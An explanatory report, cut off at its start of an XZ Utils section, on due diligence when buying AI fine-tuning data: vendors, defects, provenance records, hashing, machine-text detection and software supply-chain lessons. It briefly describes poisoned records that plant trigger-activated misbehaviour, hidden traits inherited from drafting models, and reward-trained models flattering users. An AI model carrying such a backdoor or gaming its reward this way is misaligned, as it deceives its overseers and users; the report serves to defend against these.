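# Buying Fine-Tuning Data from Outside Vendors: Due Diligence, Warranties and Acceptance Testing

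## What is bought, who sells it and what can be wrong with it

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller, chosen dataset to change its skills or behaviour. The model has already learned from a large body of text to predict how a passage continues. In the simplest kind of fine-tuning, the developer takes a prompt and a response that somebody considers good, measures how improbable the response is under the model, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make it more probable. After many such steps, the model answers new prompts in the manner of the examples. It picks up any consistent pattern in them, including mistakes and habits that nobody meant to teach.

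Developers make some of their fine-tuning data themselves and buy much of the rest from vendors. In this report, a vendor is any firm that sells finished datasets or makes them to order, and a record is one item in a dataset.

### The goods

The simplest product is the written demonstration, a prompt paired with a response that the model should imitate. Ranked answer pairs take less work, because the worker reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer trains a second model on the rankings, then rewards the first model whenever the second predicts that people would like its answer. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 report in The Verge, describes ChatGPT's early training this way and calls the signal crude because models find superficial ways to please, such as praising the user's question.

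Reasoning traces set out the steps to a solution as well as the answer. According to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the American vendor Mercor recruits people with doctorates and mathematics olympiad medals to write them. The same people write grading rubrics, lists of criteria for scoring a model's attempts at a task. Workers told The Verge that a rubric can take ten hours or more to write. Developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run.

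Records of real work are the newest of these products and among the most expensive. Huxiu reports asking prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one log of a user's actions in an application, and around 10,000 yuan for a workplace task with every operation recorded. Some vendors buy the emails, chats and business files of bankrupt companies. One of them, Humanlaya, looks for companies that had about 100 people at their peak, presumably because smaller ones leave too few records.

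Vendors also sell tasks together with simulated software in which a model can attempt them. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in that trade for the research group Epoch AI, found that tasks typically cost $200 to $2,000 each. Two founders independently told them that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Under a non-exclusive deal, the buyer's competitors can get the same data, including any defects in it.

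### The sellers

There is no reliable total for what developers spend. *Feeding the machine* put spending at over $10 billion for 2025, based on rough estimates from investors and insiders, with most of the money coming from about five companies. The vendors' growth since then suggests a considerably higher figure for 2026.

Mercor, which started in 2023 as an automated staffing agency, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. The research firm Sacra estimates that by the end of October Mercor was taking in money at a rate of $3 billion a year. In November its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced $750 million of new funding at a $20 billion valuation in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*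 and said the company's network had more than five million experts. Handshake, once a job site for college graduates, now earns close to $1 billion a year from AI training, according to Hornstein and Weinberg in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Snorkel AI, which came to the business from annotation software, raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in September, Deutscher (2026) reported in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*. The other two large American vendors are Surge AI and Scale AI. Meta has owned 49% of Scale since June 2025.

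These revenue figures somewhat overstate what the firms keep, because gross revenue includes the money a vendor passes on to its workers. At Mercor that is about two-thirds of revenue, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese account of the same documents. The firms also have few customers. Makers of large general-purpose models supplied 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year.

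### A purchase to follow

The example from here on is an invented purchase with illustrative figures. A developer orders 50,000 prompt-response pairs from an annotation firm for $500,000. The firm will deliver them in five batches of 10,000. Freelancers will write 30,000 of the pairs. A model will draft the other 20,000, and people will then edit them.

The price comes to $10 a record. If the vendor passes on two-thirds, as Mercor does, the worker gets $6.67. That pays for 13 minutes at around $30 an hour, the rate The Verge gave for Surge's platform, or one minute at the $400 an hour that recruiters now advertise for civil rights attorneys (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026). So this order buys competent general writing, and a freelancer who gets a fixed sum per record earns more by having a chatbot write the records. The order is also small, at less than 0.1%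 of what Mercor's revenue would have been for the half-year, and a developer of this size cannot count on the attention that OpenAI gets.

### From the freelancer to the developer

For each of the 30,000 records that a person is supposed to write, a freelancer opens a task on a website, reads the instructions, enters a prompt and a response, and submits them. The developer sees none of this, so it does not know whether the freelancer wrote the response, copied it, or pasted it from another model, and it may never learn who the freelancer was. The workforce also changes quickly. In Longreads (2026), the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes how four platforms hired and fired her on seven projects between February and April 2026.

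The freelancer may well work for a subcontractor. In early 2024 Scale, itself a vendor, asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers to produce coding data. Mercor began dealing with AI developers directly only after the engineers complained of missing pay. *Where does AI come from?* (2025), a study of data work in Europe, Africa and Latin America, treats such chains as ordinary outsourcing and offshoring, whose intermediaries include online platforms and conventional firms with employment contracts. Some links in the chain are hard to recognise. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) reports that data work often sits inside larger outsourcing companies, some of which describe their whole business as "call centre services". Unless the contract requires the annotation firm to name its subcontractors, the developer may not know they exist.

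Customers can see more of the work when they buy from an annotation firm. According to *Scale AI* (Sawhney, Maini and Burch, 2025), a customer of Scale's self-service product can send a small calibration batch, compare the results with the instructions, rewrite the instructions where workers misread them, and then launch the full production run. During the run, the customer can follow progress, open individual tasks and read statistics on the workers' accuracy. These checks all concern the output, and an accuracy score does not show how a worker arrived at an answer.

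The developer receives a file containing the text of each record and any extra fields the vendor chose or promised to include. Large developers openly accept this distance from the data workers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build their models, quotes Anthropic's statement that it uses several data work platforms "which are responsible for engaging and managing data workers".

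A buyer can find out more about how a vendor's annotation is done. *AIMS.au* (2025), which presents a dataset for analysing companies' statements on modern slavery, reports that the research team short-listed two annotation firms and looked into their quality controls before choosing one. The chosen firm tested the written specification on a small sample, and the team revised the specification whenever errors formed a pattern. Random checks followed at various stages. The team knew that the annotators were mainly students and graduates who had passed background checks and interviews. It estimated that it paid the firm at least $18 per hour of work, though this was not the annotators' own pay.

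### Six kinds of defect

The defects worth checking for fall into six classes, and they differ most usefully in what it takes to find them.

| Defect | How it might occur in the running purchase | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or poor content | A response contains a false statement or ignores half the prompt | A reader who knows the subject |
| Missing rights | A freelancer never signed over the copyright | Only a document |
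| Personal or confidential data | A prompt reproduces a real customer's complaint | A reader, for names and numbers; only a document, for consent and secrecy |
| Undisclosed machine-written text | A chatbot wrote some of the 30,000 "freelancer" records | Only a document, such as a log of how the record came about; a reader can suspect it |
| Poisoned records | Somebody planted records that teach the model to misbehave after a certain phrase | A reader, if the phrase looks odd; otherwise only a trained model that receives the phrase |
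| Hidden traits | The model that drafted the 20,000 records passes on a disposition of its own | Only a trained model |

Bad content is the easiest class to see, though finding it is not cheap, because the reader needs roughly the knowledge that the writer should have had. Expert involvement in making the data does not remove the problem. When OpenAI rechecked 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that people had already screened for quality, 59.4% had substantive faults, according to Huxiu. (That is the rate among the tasks it rechecked, which need not hold for the whole test.)

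The text of a record shows very little about rights or confidentiality. An email from a bankrupt company reads the same whether or not its author agreed to the sale, and a freelancer's paragraph looks no different if another client already owns it. Disputes over rights and consent depend on documents outside the dataset.

Undisclosed machine text is probably the most common defect that readers miss. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for research and data work, admit to using language models for open-ended questions. If the same share of the developer's freelancers did so for every record, and all freelancers wrote the same number of records, 10,200 of the 30,000 supposedly human records would be machine text. The dataset would then hold 30,200 machine-written records instead of the 20,000 the developer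 had agreed to. The 34% is self-reported and comes from other kinds of task, so it gives only an order of magnitude. But buyers do worry about this. A researcher at a newer AI lab asked Barber and Denain how to make sure that contractors are "not just using LLMs".

Checking whether annotators agree does not help a buyer detect workers who use language models. Buyers often have two people label the same item and treat agreement as a sign of care. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured agreement on annotation tasks from 14 published papers. Language models agreed with the human annotators about as well as the humans agreed with one another, while 165 crowd workers agreed with those annotators less. Those were labelling tasks, and model use may be easier to detect in free writing. For labels and rankings, though, a buyer who relies on agreement alone would see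 nothing wrong with a worker who had handed the job to a model, and might well promote that worker.

A developer has reason to object to machine-written records even when they are good, because it paid for something else and the terms of the model's provider may forbid using the model's output to train other models. A model trained on another model's output can also take on dispositions of that model from records that carry no readable sign of them (last row of the table), so a developer that does not know which model wrote a record does not know what to test for.

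Unlike other faulty records, poisoned records are planted by someone who is trying to get them past the buyer. That person will make them read well and will not log them truthfully. Training a model on them may not expose them either, because the model may behave normally until someone enters the phrase that triggers the planted behavior.

### Why the seller knows more

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to explain how a market can fail when only the seller knows the quality of the goods. The argument applies to the running example, with a few more invented numbers. Suppose half the vendors are careful, and their dataset costs $450,000 to make and is worth $600,000 to the developer. The other half are careless and spend $150,000 on a dataset worth $200,000. A developer that cannot tell the two apart will pay at most the average value, $400,000. At that price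 the careful vendors lose $50,000 on every sale, so they leave the market. The developer then knows that only careless vendors remain and offers no more than $200,000, although both sides would have gained from trading the good dataset. With these costs and values, the careful vendors stay only if they make up at least 62.5% of the market, and paying $500,000 makes sense for the developer only if they make up at least 75%.

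Reputation reduces this problem somewhat, but how much depends on when a buyer finds out what it bought. Economists distinguish search goods, whose quality a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, whose quality becomes clear in use, and credence goods, whose quality the buyer may never learn. Phillip Nelson drew the first distinction in 1970, and Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods in 1973. A fine-tuning dataset is all three. A sample shows the developer the format and the standard of writing, but the developer learns whether the data improves a model only by training on it. Huxiu reports that Chinese developers now run ablations, which compare models trained with and without a given dataset, and have blacklisted vendors whose data turned out to be poor. Reputation is a strong incentive where a few customers provide most of a vendor's income. It does little to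 ensure that a person wrote the records or that the vendor had the right to sell them, because a developer can use the data for years, be pleased with the model, and never find out.

Scale's work for Google shows how hard it is for an outsider to establish whether bad data reached a customer. According to Futurism, the magazine Inc. obtained internal documents describing 11 months in 2023 and 2024 in which contributors to a programme meant for experts submitted gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes", and in many cases got paid for it. Scale's spokesman responded, in a statement reproduced in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), that the company had safeguards to remove spam "before anything goes to customers". Both accounts could be true, and checking would require the log Scale kept of what it removed and when.

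In Akerlof's used-car market, the seller knows the quality of the car. An annotation firm often knows less about its data because, like the developer, it sees only what its supplier delivers. It can inspect the records a subcontractor sent but not how the freelancer made them. A vendor may therefore sign a statement that people wrote 30,000 of the records, sincerely believe it, and be wrong about 10,000 of them.

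## Establishing where the data came from

A vendor's honest statement can still be wrong, so a buyer needs logs and documents made during the work. These form the provenance record, which shows who or what made each example, from what sources, when and under what rights. The buyer should ask for it before the first freelancer starts, because most of it is impossible to reconstruct later.

Testing a finished model is an unreliable fallback for catching planted behaviour. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, worked on such tests for several years in its TrojAI programme. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the problem as unsolved for large language models and list "rigorous data sourcing" first among their layered defences. They also concede that no single organisation can fully vet the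 external public datasets and pre-trained models it uses. A buyer ordering 50,000 records from a vendor is better placed, because it can make the provenance record a condition of the sale.

### What the record should contain

Buyers need to know where each record came from, not just how the dataset as a whole was made. "Part written by freelancers, part drafted by a model" accurately describes the purchase in the running example, but nobody can tell from it whether a person wrote record 12,408. Every record needs an identifier, and the vendor should fill in the following fields for each one.

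Under "sources", the vendor states whether the freelancer wrote from scratch or adapted an existing text, and names any text used. This helps the buyer rule out material that is confidential or used without the necessary rights. The entry depends on the freelancer's honesty, but a freelancer who adapts a real customer's complaint has to either disclose it or make a false entry, and a warranty can cover a false entry more easily than an omission.

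A buyer can check some collection dates without visiting the vendor. For example, if the log lists a model version as drafting a record in March, but the model's maker released that version in May, the log is wrong. Dates also show which version of a platform's terms a worker had accepted, which can affect rights to the data. Text that can be shown to predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is very unlikely to come from a chatbot.

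The buyer needs a pseudonym for each worker, the worker's country, any qualification the vendor tested, and the name of every firm between the worker and the vendor. The vendor can keep the real names to itself. Pseudonyms help the buyer detect undisclosed machine text, because a worker who submits 90 polished answers in an evening stands out only if somebody can group the records by worker. They also help a little with poisoned records, because a buyer who finds one can use the pseudonym to find everything else from that account. Vendors may refuse to name subcontractors for fear that the buyer will go to them directly. That fear is reasonable, since Mercor supplied Scale before competing with it, but a promise from the buyer not to approach the subcontractors for a year or two should address it.

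The buyer also needs the instructions exactly as the workers saw them, with the date of each revision. If the wording caused an error, that error will recur throughout the records made under that version, so the buyer knows where to look for more. The instructions show whether the vendor forbade workers to use chatbots, allowed it, or never mentioned it.

After a freelancer submits a record, it may go through a spelling tool, an editor, a search for duplicates and a quality filter. The vendor should list these steps in order, with what each one changed and how many records it removed. If the quality filter kept only the half of the answers that a model scored highest, the dataset reflects that model's scoring criteria, even though people wrote the answers.

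The licence field identifies the document that gives the vendor its rights in each record and in any source the record draws on. At this stage the buyer checks only that the document exists and covers the record.

For the 20,000 machine-drafted records, the vendor should give the exact model and version, the system prompt and the base model family, not just a description such as "a leading commercial model". Makers update models without changing the product name, so the name alone does not identify which model wrote the text. The system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before each request, can give the drafts a persona or a slant. The base model family matters because a model trained on another model's output picks up hidden traits mainly when the two share a base model. If the vendor fine-tuned the drafting model itself, the buyer should ask what data it used. These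 details do not rule out a hidden trait, but the buyer can use them to work out which model to suspect and whose terms of use apply.

### The available formats

No standard format in wide use by 2025 has a place for all of this. The oldest is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) adapted in *Datasheets for Datasets* from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and test results. The maker of a dataset answers questions in prose about its purpose, contents, collection and recommended uses. Some of the questions are useful to a buyer, such as who collected the data and whether it came from the people concerned or through third parties. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) concludes that only a few security questions need adding. Bought fine-tuning data needs more additions than that, because the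 questions predate chatbots and none specifically covers the version or prompt of a model used to draft the data. Software also cannot easily check whether a prose answer is complete.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, proposed a more uniform approach in its *Data and Trust Aliance Release* (2023), with eight standards covering source, legal rights, privacy, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and lineage (the earlier datasets from which a dataset descends). Version 1.0.0 turned these into 22 fields, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of a site that demonstrates them. The issuer and source fields are the valuable ones here because, as the CDP Institute explains, they require the name of the legal entity that created the data even when a different organisation issues the dataset. This helps expose subcontractors. But the fields describe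 a dataset as a whole, so a general entry for "method" cannot show which records came from the freelancers and which came from the model.

Croissant, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, is a machine-readable format for describing a dataset's files, their structure and their hashes. An extension adds fields for the annotation platform, the annotators' demographics and any automatic annotation tools. Croissant is mainly meant to let software find and load datasets, and the 2024 version records little about rights beyond the licence.

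Software firms use SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX to write bills of materials, which list a program's components. The dataset part of SPDX has fields for the collection process, preprocessing, known bias and sensitive personal information, with free text for the first two. CycloneDX treats a dataset as another component and records its classification, its licence and the organisations that own and look after it. Both formats suit a developer that already keeps such lists for its code, though neither has a dedicated field for the worker who produced a record.

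A buyer can use one of the machine-readable formats for the dataset and attach a plain table with a row for each record, which is workable even at scale. For the example purchase, the table would have 50,000 rows and perhaps a dozen columns. Software can find every blank cell in seconds, and a vendor that kept no logs will struggle to fill the table without inventing entries. A full table can still be false.

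### Why public summaries are too coarse

Developers in the European Union and California must now publish information about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets its format. The summary covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning. A firm that modifies another developer's model heavily enough to become a provider itself reports only the data it added. The AI Office, which enforces the rules, can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

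The purchase in the running example would probably appear in two places on this form. The freelancers' 30,000 records would go under "other sources of data", where a provider describes the human-labelled datasets it commissioned in a narrative of any length. The other 20,000 count as synthetic data, for which the provider must name the drafting model if that model is on the market. A developer with this duty therefore cannot complete its summary unless the vendor discloses which model it used.

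The form asks for much less about other purchases. For datasets licensed from rights holders, a provider need only tick a box and state the type of content. It must name private datasets from other third parties only if they are already publicly known. The provider reports size by choosing one of three ranges. At an assumed 500 tokens a record (a token is a word or part of one), the purchase in the running example contains 25 million tokens. The lowest range, "less than 1 billion", includes amounts almost forty times as large.

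Few providers had published summaries before enforcement began. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four in January 2026 and a similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It scored the five documents against 242 criteria. The summary for the Swiss model family Apertus got 93% for transparency, and Microsoft's document got 33%. Microsoft had answered a question about whether public data had gone into training by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

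The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, dated 2 September 2026, contains disclosures on the types and quantities of data that apply to that model "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so a buyer cannot learn from them how the version its vendor used differs from the others.

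The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), in force since January 2026, lists twelve things that a developer must publish. They include the sources or owners of its datasets, the number of data points, whether it bought or licensed the data, whether the data contains personal information and whether it used synthetic data. The law counts fine-tuning as training. The law firm Goodwin (2026) advises companies that materially modify other firms' models to check whether the statute covers them.

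The statute asks only for a "high-level summary", and developers have taken it at its word. The first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic stop well short of details on particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). In Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), commissioned datasets and "synthetic distilled data" appear only as categories. xAI has sued to overturn the law. A federal judge refused in March to suspend it, Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. The appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

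These summaries would not be much more useful to a buyer even if compliance improved. They describe the data used to train a finished model, and an annotation firm that releases no model has no duty to publish a summary. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. Even if a court accepts that argument, it is a poor reason to withhold a provenance record in a private sale, where a confidentiality agreement can cover the record.

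### Fixing a delivery with hashes

A provenance record is of little use if somebody can change the data afterwards without anyone noticing. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a string of 64 characters. The string for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the string for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Even a small change to a file produces an unrelated string, and nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 string. Anyone who keeps the string can therefore check later that the file has not changed, without trusting the people who stored it.

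In the running example, the vendor and the developer first agree on an exact file format, because saving the same text with different line endings changes the hash. The vendor then hashes each of the 10,000 records in a batch, lists the hashes in a manifest, hashes the manifest and signs that final hash. The developer recalculates the hashes when the batch arrives and again before training. If the two later disagree about what the vendor delivered, they can settle it by checking the data against the signed manifest. Because each record has its own hash, the developer can delete one, say because a customer recognises a private complaint in a prompt, and still verify the other 9,999.

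Hashes can protect the logs in the same way. Each evening, the vendor sends the developer the hash of that day's production log and keeps the log itself. If the vendor has to hand over the log in a dispute months later, the developer can use the hash to check whether it is the original or one the vendor wrote later.

Government guidance supports most of this. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), issued with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends an append-only, signed database that logs where data came from and every later change. It also recommends that fine-tuning datasets carry digital signatures and that whoever revises the data sign the revision. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the developer should abort the run and look for changes.

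The guidance also describes an attack on datasets that contain links to web content instead of the content itself. When a linked domain expires, anyone can buy it and replace the content. A hash recorded at collection can reveal the change, because the new content won't match it. The agencies estimate that this attack costs roughly $1,000 in many cases, and $60 for one large image collection.

The agencies' advice on certification is weaker. They suggest that buyers require dataset providers to certify that their datasets are free from "known compromised data", but a vendor that has never looked for compromised data can honestly certify this. The same document makes a more useful suggestion, that those who compile datasets describe how they filtered them and supply evidence, such as test results, that the filters work.

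A matching hash proves only that the data has not changed since it was hashed. If a freelancer pastes in a chatbot's answer and logs it as original work, the vendor will hash and sign a false entry, and the developer's check will still pass. Software buyers can learn somewhat more from signed build records, because the system that builds a program can also record how it did so, whereas a data vendor's system does not capture everything a freelancer does.

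### Freelancers who use chatbots

The false entry most worth preparing for is chatbot text credited to a freelancer. The first well-known estimate of how often workers use chatbots this way dates from 2023, when Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke data and a purpose-built classifier, they estimated that 33% to 46% had used a language model. The study was small, covered only one task, and took place a few months after ChatGPT came out.

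A follow-up on Prolific by the same group and others put model use at about 30%. Asking workers not to use models and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the figure by about half. The later self-reported figure of 34% is in the same range. All these numbers come from survey and small-task platforms, so they are weaker evidence about the better-paid experts who work through firms like Mercor.

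Blocking copy and paste has probably become less useful since then. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answers online surveys by itself. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks and typed its answers one key at a time, with plausible typos and corrections. A vendor should still keep keystroke logs, because most people who cheat don't fake their typing, but a natural-looking log is now only weak evidence that a person wrote the answers.

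Detectors of machine-written text have improved a great deal since 2023. OpenAI withdrew its own detector that July, after reporting that it caught only 26% of machine text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. The same year, Liang and colleagues found that several detectors flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native English speakers, a serious fault when checking data from a vendor with workers in many countries. Jabarian and Imas compared detectors in 2025 and found that the best commercial one, Pangram, made almost no errors on medium and long passages and slightly more on short ones, while an open-source detector was too inaccurate for serious use. Experienced readers can also do very well. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had five people who often write with chatbots judge 300 articles, and their majority vote misjudged only one.

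These results may not carry over to a particular order. Freelancers' answers can be short, people may have edited them, and the models now in use are newer than those in the tests. A buyer can run its own test on, for example, 500 texts written under its supervision and 500 from current models on the same prompts. Even if the detector flags none of the 500 human texts, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (the 95% upper limit, roughly 3 divided by 500).

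A single flag is more trustworthy when chatbot use is common. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. If 34% of the 30,000 freelancer records are machine-written, it correctly flags 9,180 of them and wrongly flags 198 human ones, so almost every flag is right. If only 2% are machine-written, it correctly flags 540 and wrongly flags 294, so about a third of the flagged records were written by humans.

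The total number of flags is informative even when single flags are not. The share of machine text is roughly

(share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

If a detector catches 90% of machine-written records, wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, and flags 3,000 of the 30,000 records delivered, the estimated machine-written share is (10% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or about 10%. Grouping the flags by worker also helps show whose records to check. A freelancer who wrote 100 records honestly should get about one flag, so 40 flags need explaining. The freelancer may still be honest, because a detector that misjudges someone's style will do so repeatedly. A short supervised writing test will usually show whether the detector is misjudging the freelancer's style.

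Detectors cannot check ranked answer pairs for model use, because the worker supplies only a mark. They also cannot replace missing entries in a provenance record, because a flag does not reliably identify the model. If the developer can accept some machine text, it may do better to let freelancers use one approved model inside the vendor's own tool, which logs each request. Those records would then be correctly labeled and name the model, and the developer should pay less for them.

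### A record with two gaps

In the running example, the vendor sends its provenance record with the first batch of 10,000. The batch contains 6,000 freelancer records and 4,000 machine drafts, and the vendor says the other four batches will follow the same pattern. All entries are illustrative.

| Field | The vendor's entry for batch 1 |
|---|---|
| Sources | Freelancers wrote from scratch; the model drafted from 400 topic descriptions by the vendor's staff |
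| Collection dates | 5 to 23 October 2026 |
| Workers and subcontractors | 3,600 records from 36 of the vendor's own freelancers, with pseudonyms and keystroke logs; 2,400 from "a trusted partner" **(gap)** |
| Instructions | Version 1.2, attached; forbids chatbots |
| Edits and filters | Editors rejected 900 of 6,900 freelancer submissions and revised all 4,000 drafts; log available |
| Licences | Each freelancer assigns copyright to the vendor; contract form attached |
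| Drafting model | "A leading commercial model"; no version or base model family **(gap)** |
| System prompt | Attached |
| Hashes | SHA-256 for each record; signed manifest |

The unnamed partner would supply 12,000 records over the five batches for $120,000. The developer does not know who wrote them or whether the writers signed the contract form, and it has no evidence that they obeyed the ban on chatbots. The vendor can name the partner within a day and collect the signed contracts within a week or so, but it cannot produce keystroke logs for text already written unless the partner kept them. Without those logs, the developer should reject the 2,400 records or treat them as the work of an unknown model.

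The missing model details affect 20,000 records and $200,000. The developer cannot check the provider's terms or choose its tests for hidden traits until it has these details. The vendor may be able to supply them quickly, because the provider's invoices and the vendor's request logs should show which model it used. If the vendor kept neither, it will have to draft the 4,000 records again.

The developer should hold payment for the first batch and tell the vendor not to start the second until it has dealt with both gaps. The gaps now affect 6,400 records and would affect 32,000 by the fifth batch.

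## What software buyers do about code they cannot inspect

A company that buys software has much the same problem as a developer that buys data. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine code, which computers run and hardly anyone can read. Translating the code and adding the ready-made components it needs is called the build. Commercial buyers usually receive only the result. In recent years they have begun to ask suppliers for evidence of how a program was made, and some of that evidence is stronger than anything a data vendor can offer.

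### What each kind of evidence proves

When someone discovers a flaw in a software component, a buyer with a software bill of materials (SBOM) for each of its programs can quickly look up which programs contain that component. But the buyer is relying on the supplier's account of what went into each program.

An attestation is a signed statement of how somebody made a thing. The open framework in-toto provides a common format for attestations about each step in making a program, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, an industry specification) sets out what they should contain. The server that runs the build records which source code went in, which process ran and what came out. The value of this record depends on how hard it is to forge, so SLSA's current version, 1.2, grades builds by level:

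- At Level 1 the record exists, but it may be unsigned and is trivial to fake.
- At Level 2 a hosted build server generates and signs the record itself, so nobody can alter the program afterwards without the change showing.
- At Level 3 the server also keeps separate builds from influencing each other, and keeps the signing key away from the build steps that the supplier's programmers control. To fake the record, an attacker would have to break into the server.

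Even Level 3 is no evidence that the source code is good, and it does not protect against a malicious closed-source supplier. It also covers only one program at a time, so a Level 3 program can contain components with no record.

Reproducible builds require less trust. A build is reproducible if repeating it with the same inputs gives a bit-for-bit identical program. Anyone with the source code can then build a second copy and compare the two. If they match, the program came from that source, unless the same fault affected both builds. Many builds fail this test for harmless reasons, such as a timestamp in the output. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, rebuilt the core tools of the Linux distribution NixOS from 17 points between 2017 and 2023. At 12 of those points, one or two packages did not match. Commercial buyers face a bigger obstacle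 because they don't have the source code, and many suppliers will not show it to an independent rebuilder.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. Attackers whom the US government later identified as Russian foreign intelligence got into the company's network in 2019. In February 2020 they installed malware on its build server. When a build of Orion started, the malware replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor (a hidden way in). It restored the original once the compiler finished, so programmers who checked their source code afterwards found nothing wrong.

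SolarWinds signed the finished update with its genuine certificate and began shipping it in March. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the attackers used it to break further into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The security firm FireEye, one of the victims, found the backdoor that December while investigating the theft of its own tools.

Customers could not detect the backdoor by checking the signature, because the update really did come from SolarWinds. An SBOM would have looked normal as well. According to SLSA's summary of the case, the framework's higher levels would have made it harder for the attackers to forge the build record and to stay on the server. This modest claim seems right, since an attacker with full control of the server might have got it to sign a false record. A second build on an unconnected machine would probably have exposed the backdoor if Orion's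 build was reproducible. Customers had no source code to rebuild from, but SolarWinds did, and it has since started to run parallel builds and compare them.

### What governments ask of suppliers

In May 2021 President Biden issued an executive order on cybersecurity in response to SolarWinds and other attacks. The White House budget office, OMB, followed it in September 2022 with memorandum M-22-18, which told federal agencies to obtain a self-attestation from software producers, a declaration that they followed a set of secure development practices, before using their products. A standard form came into use in 2024. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* describes the form as intended to give agencies a uniform way to evaluate suppliers after SolarWinds.

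The form relied on the supplier's word. In January 2025 President Biden ordered suppliers to send supporting evidence to the cybersecurity agency CISA for checking, but President Trump cancelled that plan in June. On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew the whole requirement. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Vought (2026) called the old process "unproven and burdensome". He objected that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from setting requirements to suit their own needs, and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a full inventory of their software and hardware and set their own policies for checking it. They may keep using the form and may write contracts that entitle them to an SBOM on request.

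"Burdensome" is debatable. Lipner, in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, writes for the industry group SAFECode that any supplier with a mature security programme could meet the requirements, and that the group mainly complained that the form covered too few practices. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty for suppliers now that each agency can choose its own approach. "Unproven" is the better criticism, because a supplier in SolarWinds' position could have signed the form in good faith, not knowing about the program on its build server. A signed form does provide somebody to hold responsible if the statement turns out to be a lie.

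The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes binding duties, though most do not apply yet. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of hardware and software have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe security incident. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours of first becoming aware of the problem, followed by a final report. The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or a month after the fuller notice for an incident. The reporting duty also covers products already on the market.

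From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also exercise due diligence over third-party components and draw up an SBOM that covers at least the top-level ones. The guidance the Commission published in July is non-binding, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11 2026* (2026). The minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity* (2026) state that SBOMs under the Act are only for handling vulnerabilities, not for proving how a product was built. The Act probably doesn't cover a dataset sold on its own, so a data buyer that wants prompt warning of a bad batch has to ask for it in the contract.

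### XZ Utils

The SolarWinds attackers had to break in, but the attacker who compromised XZ Utils, a free compression tool found on most Linux systems, was a maintainer of the project.

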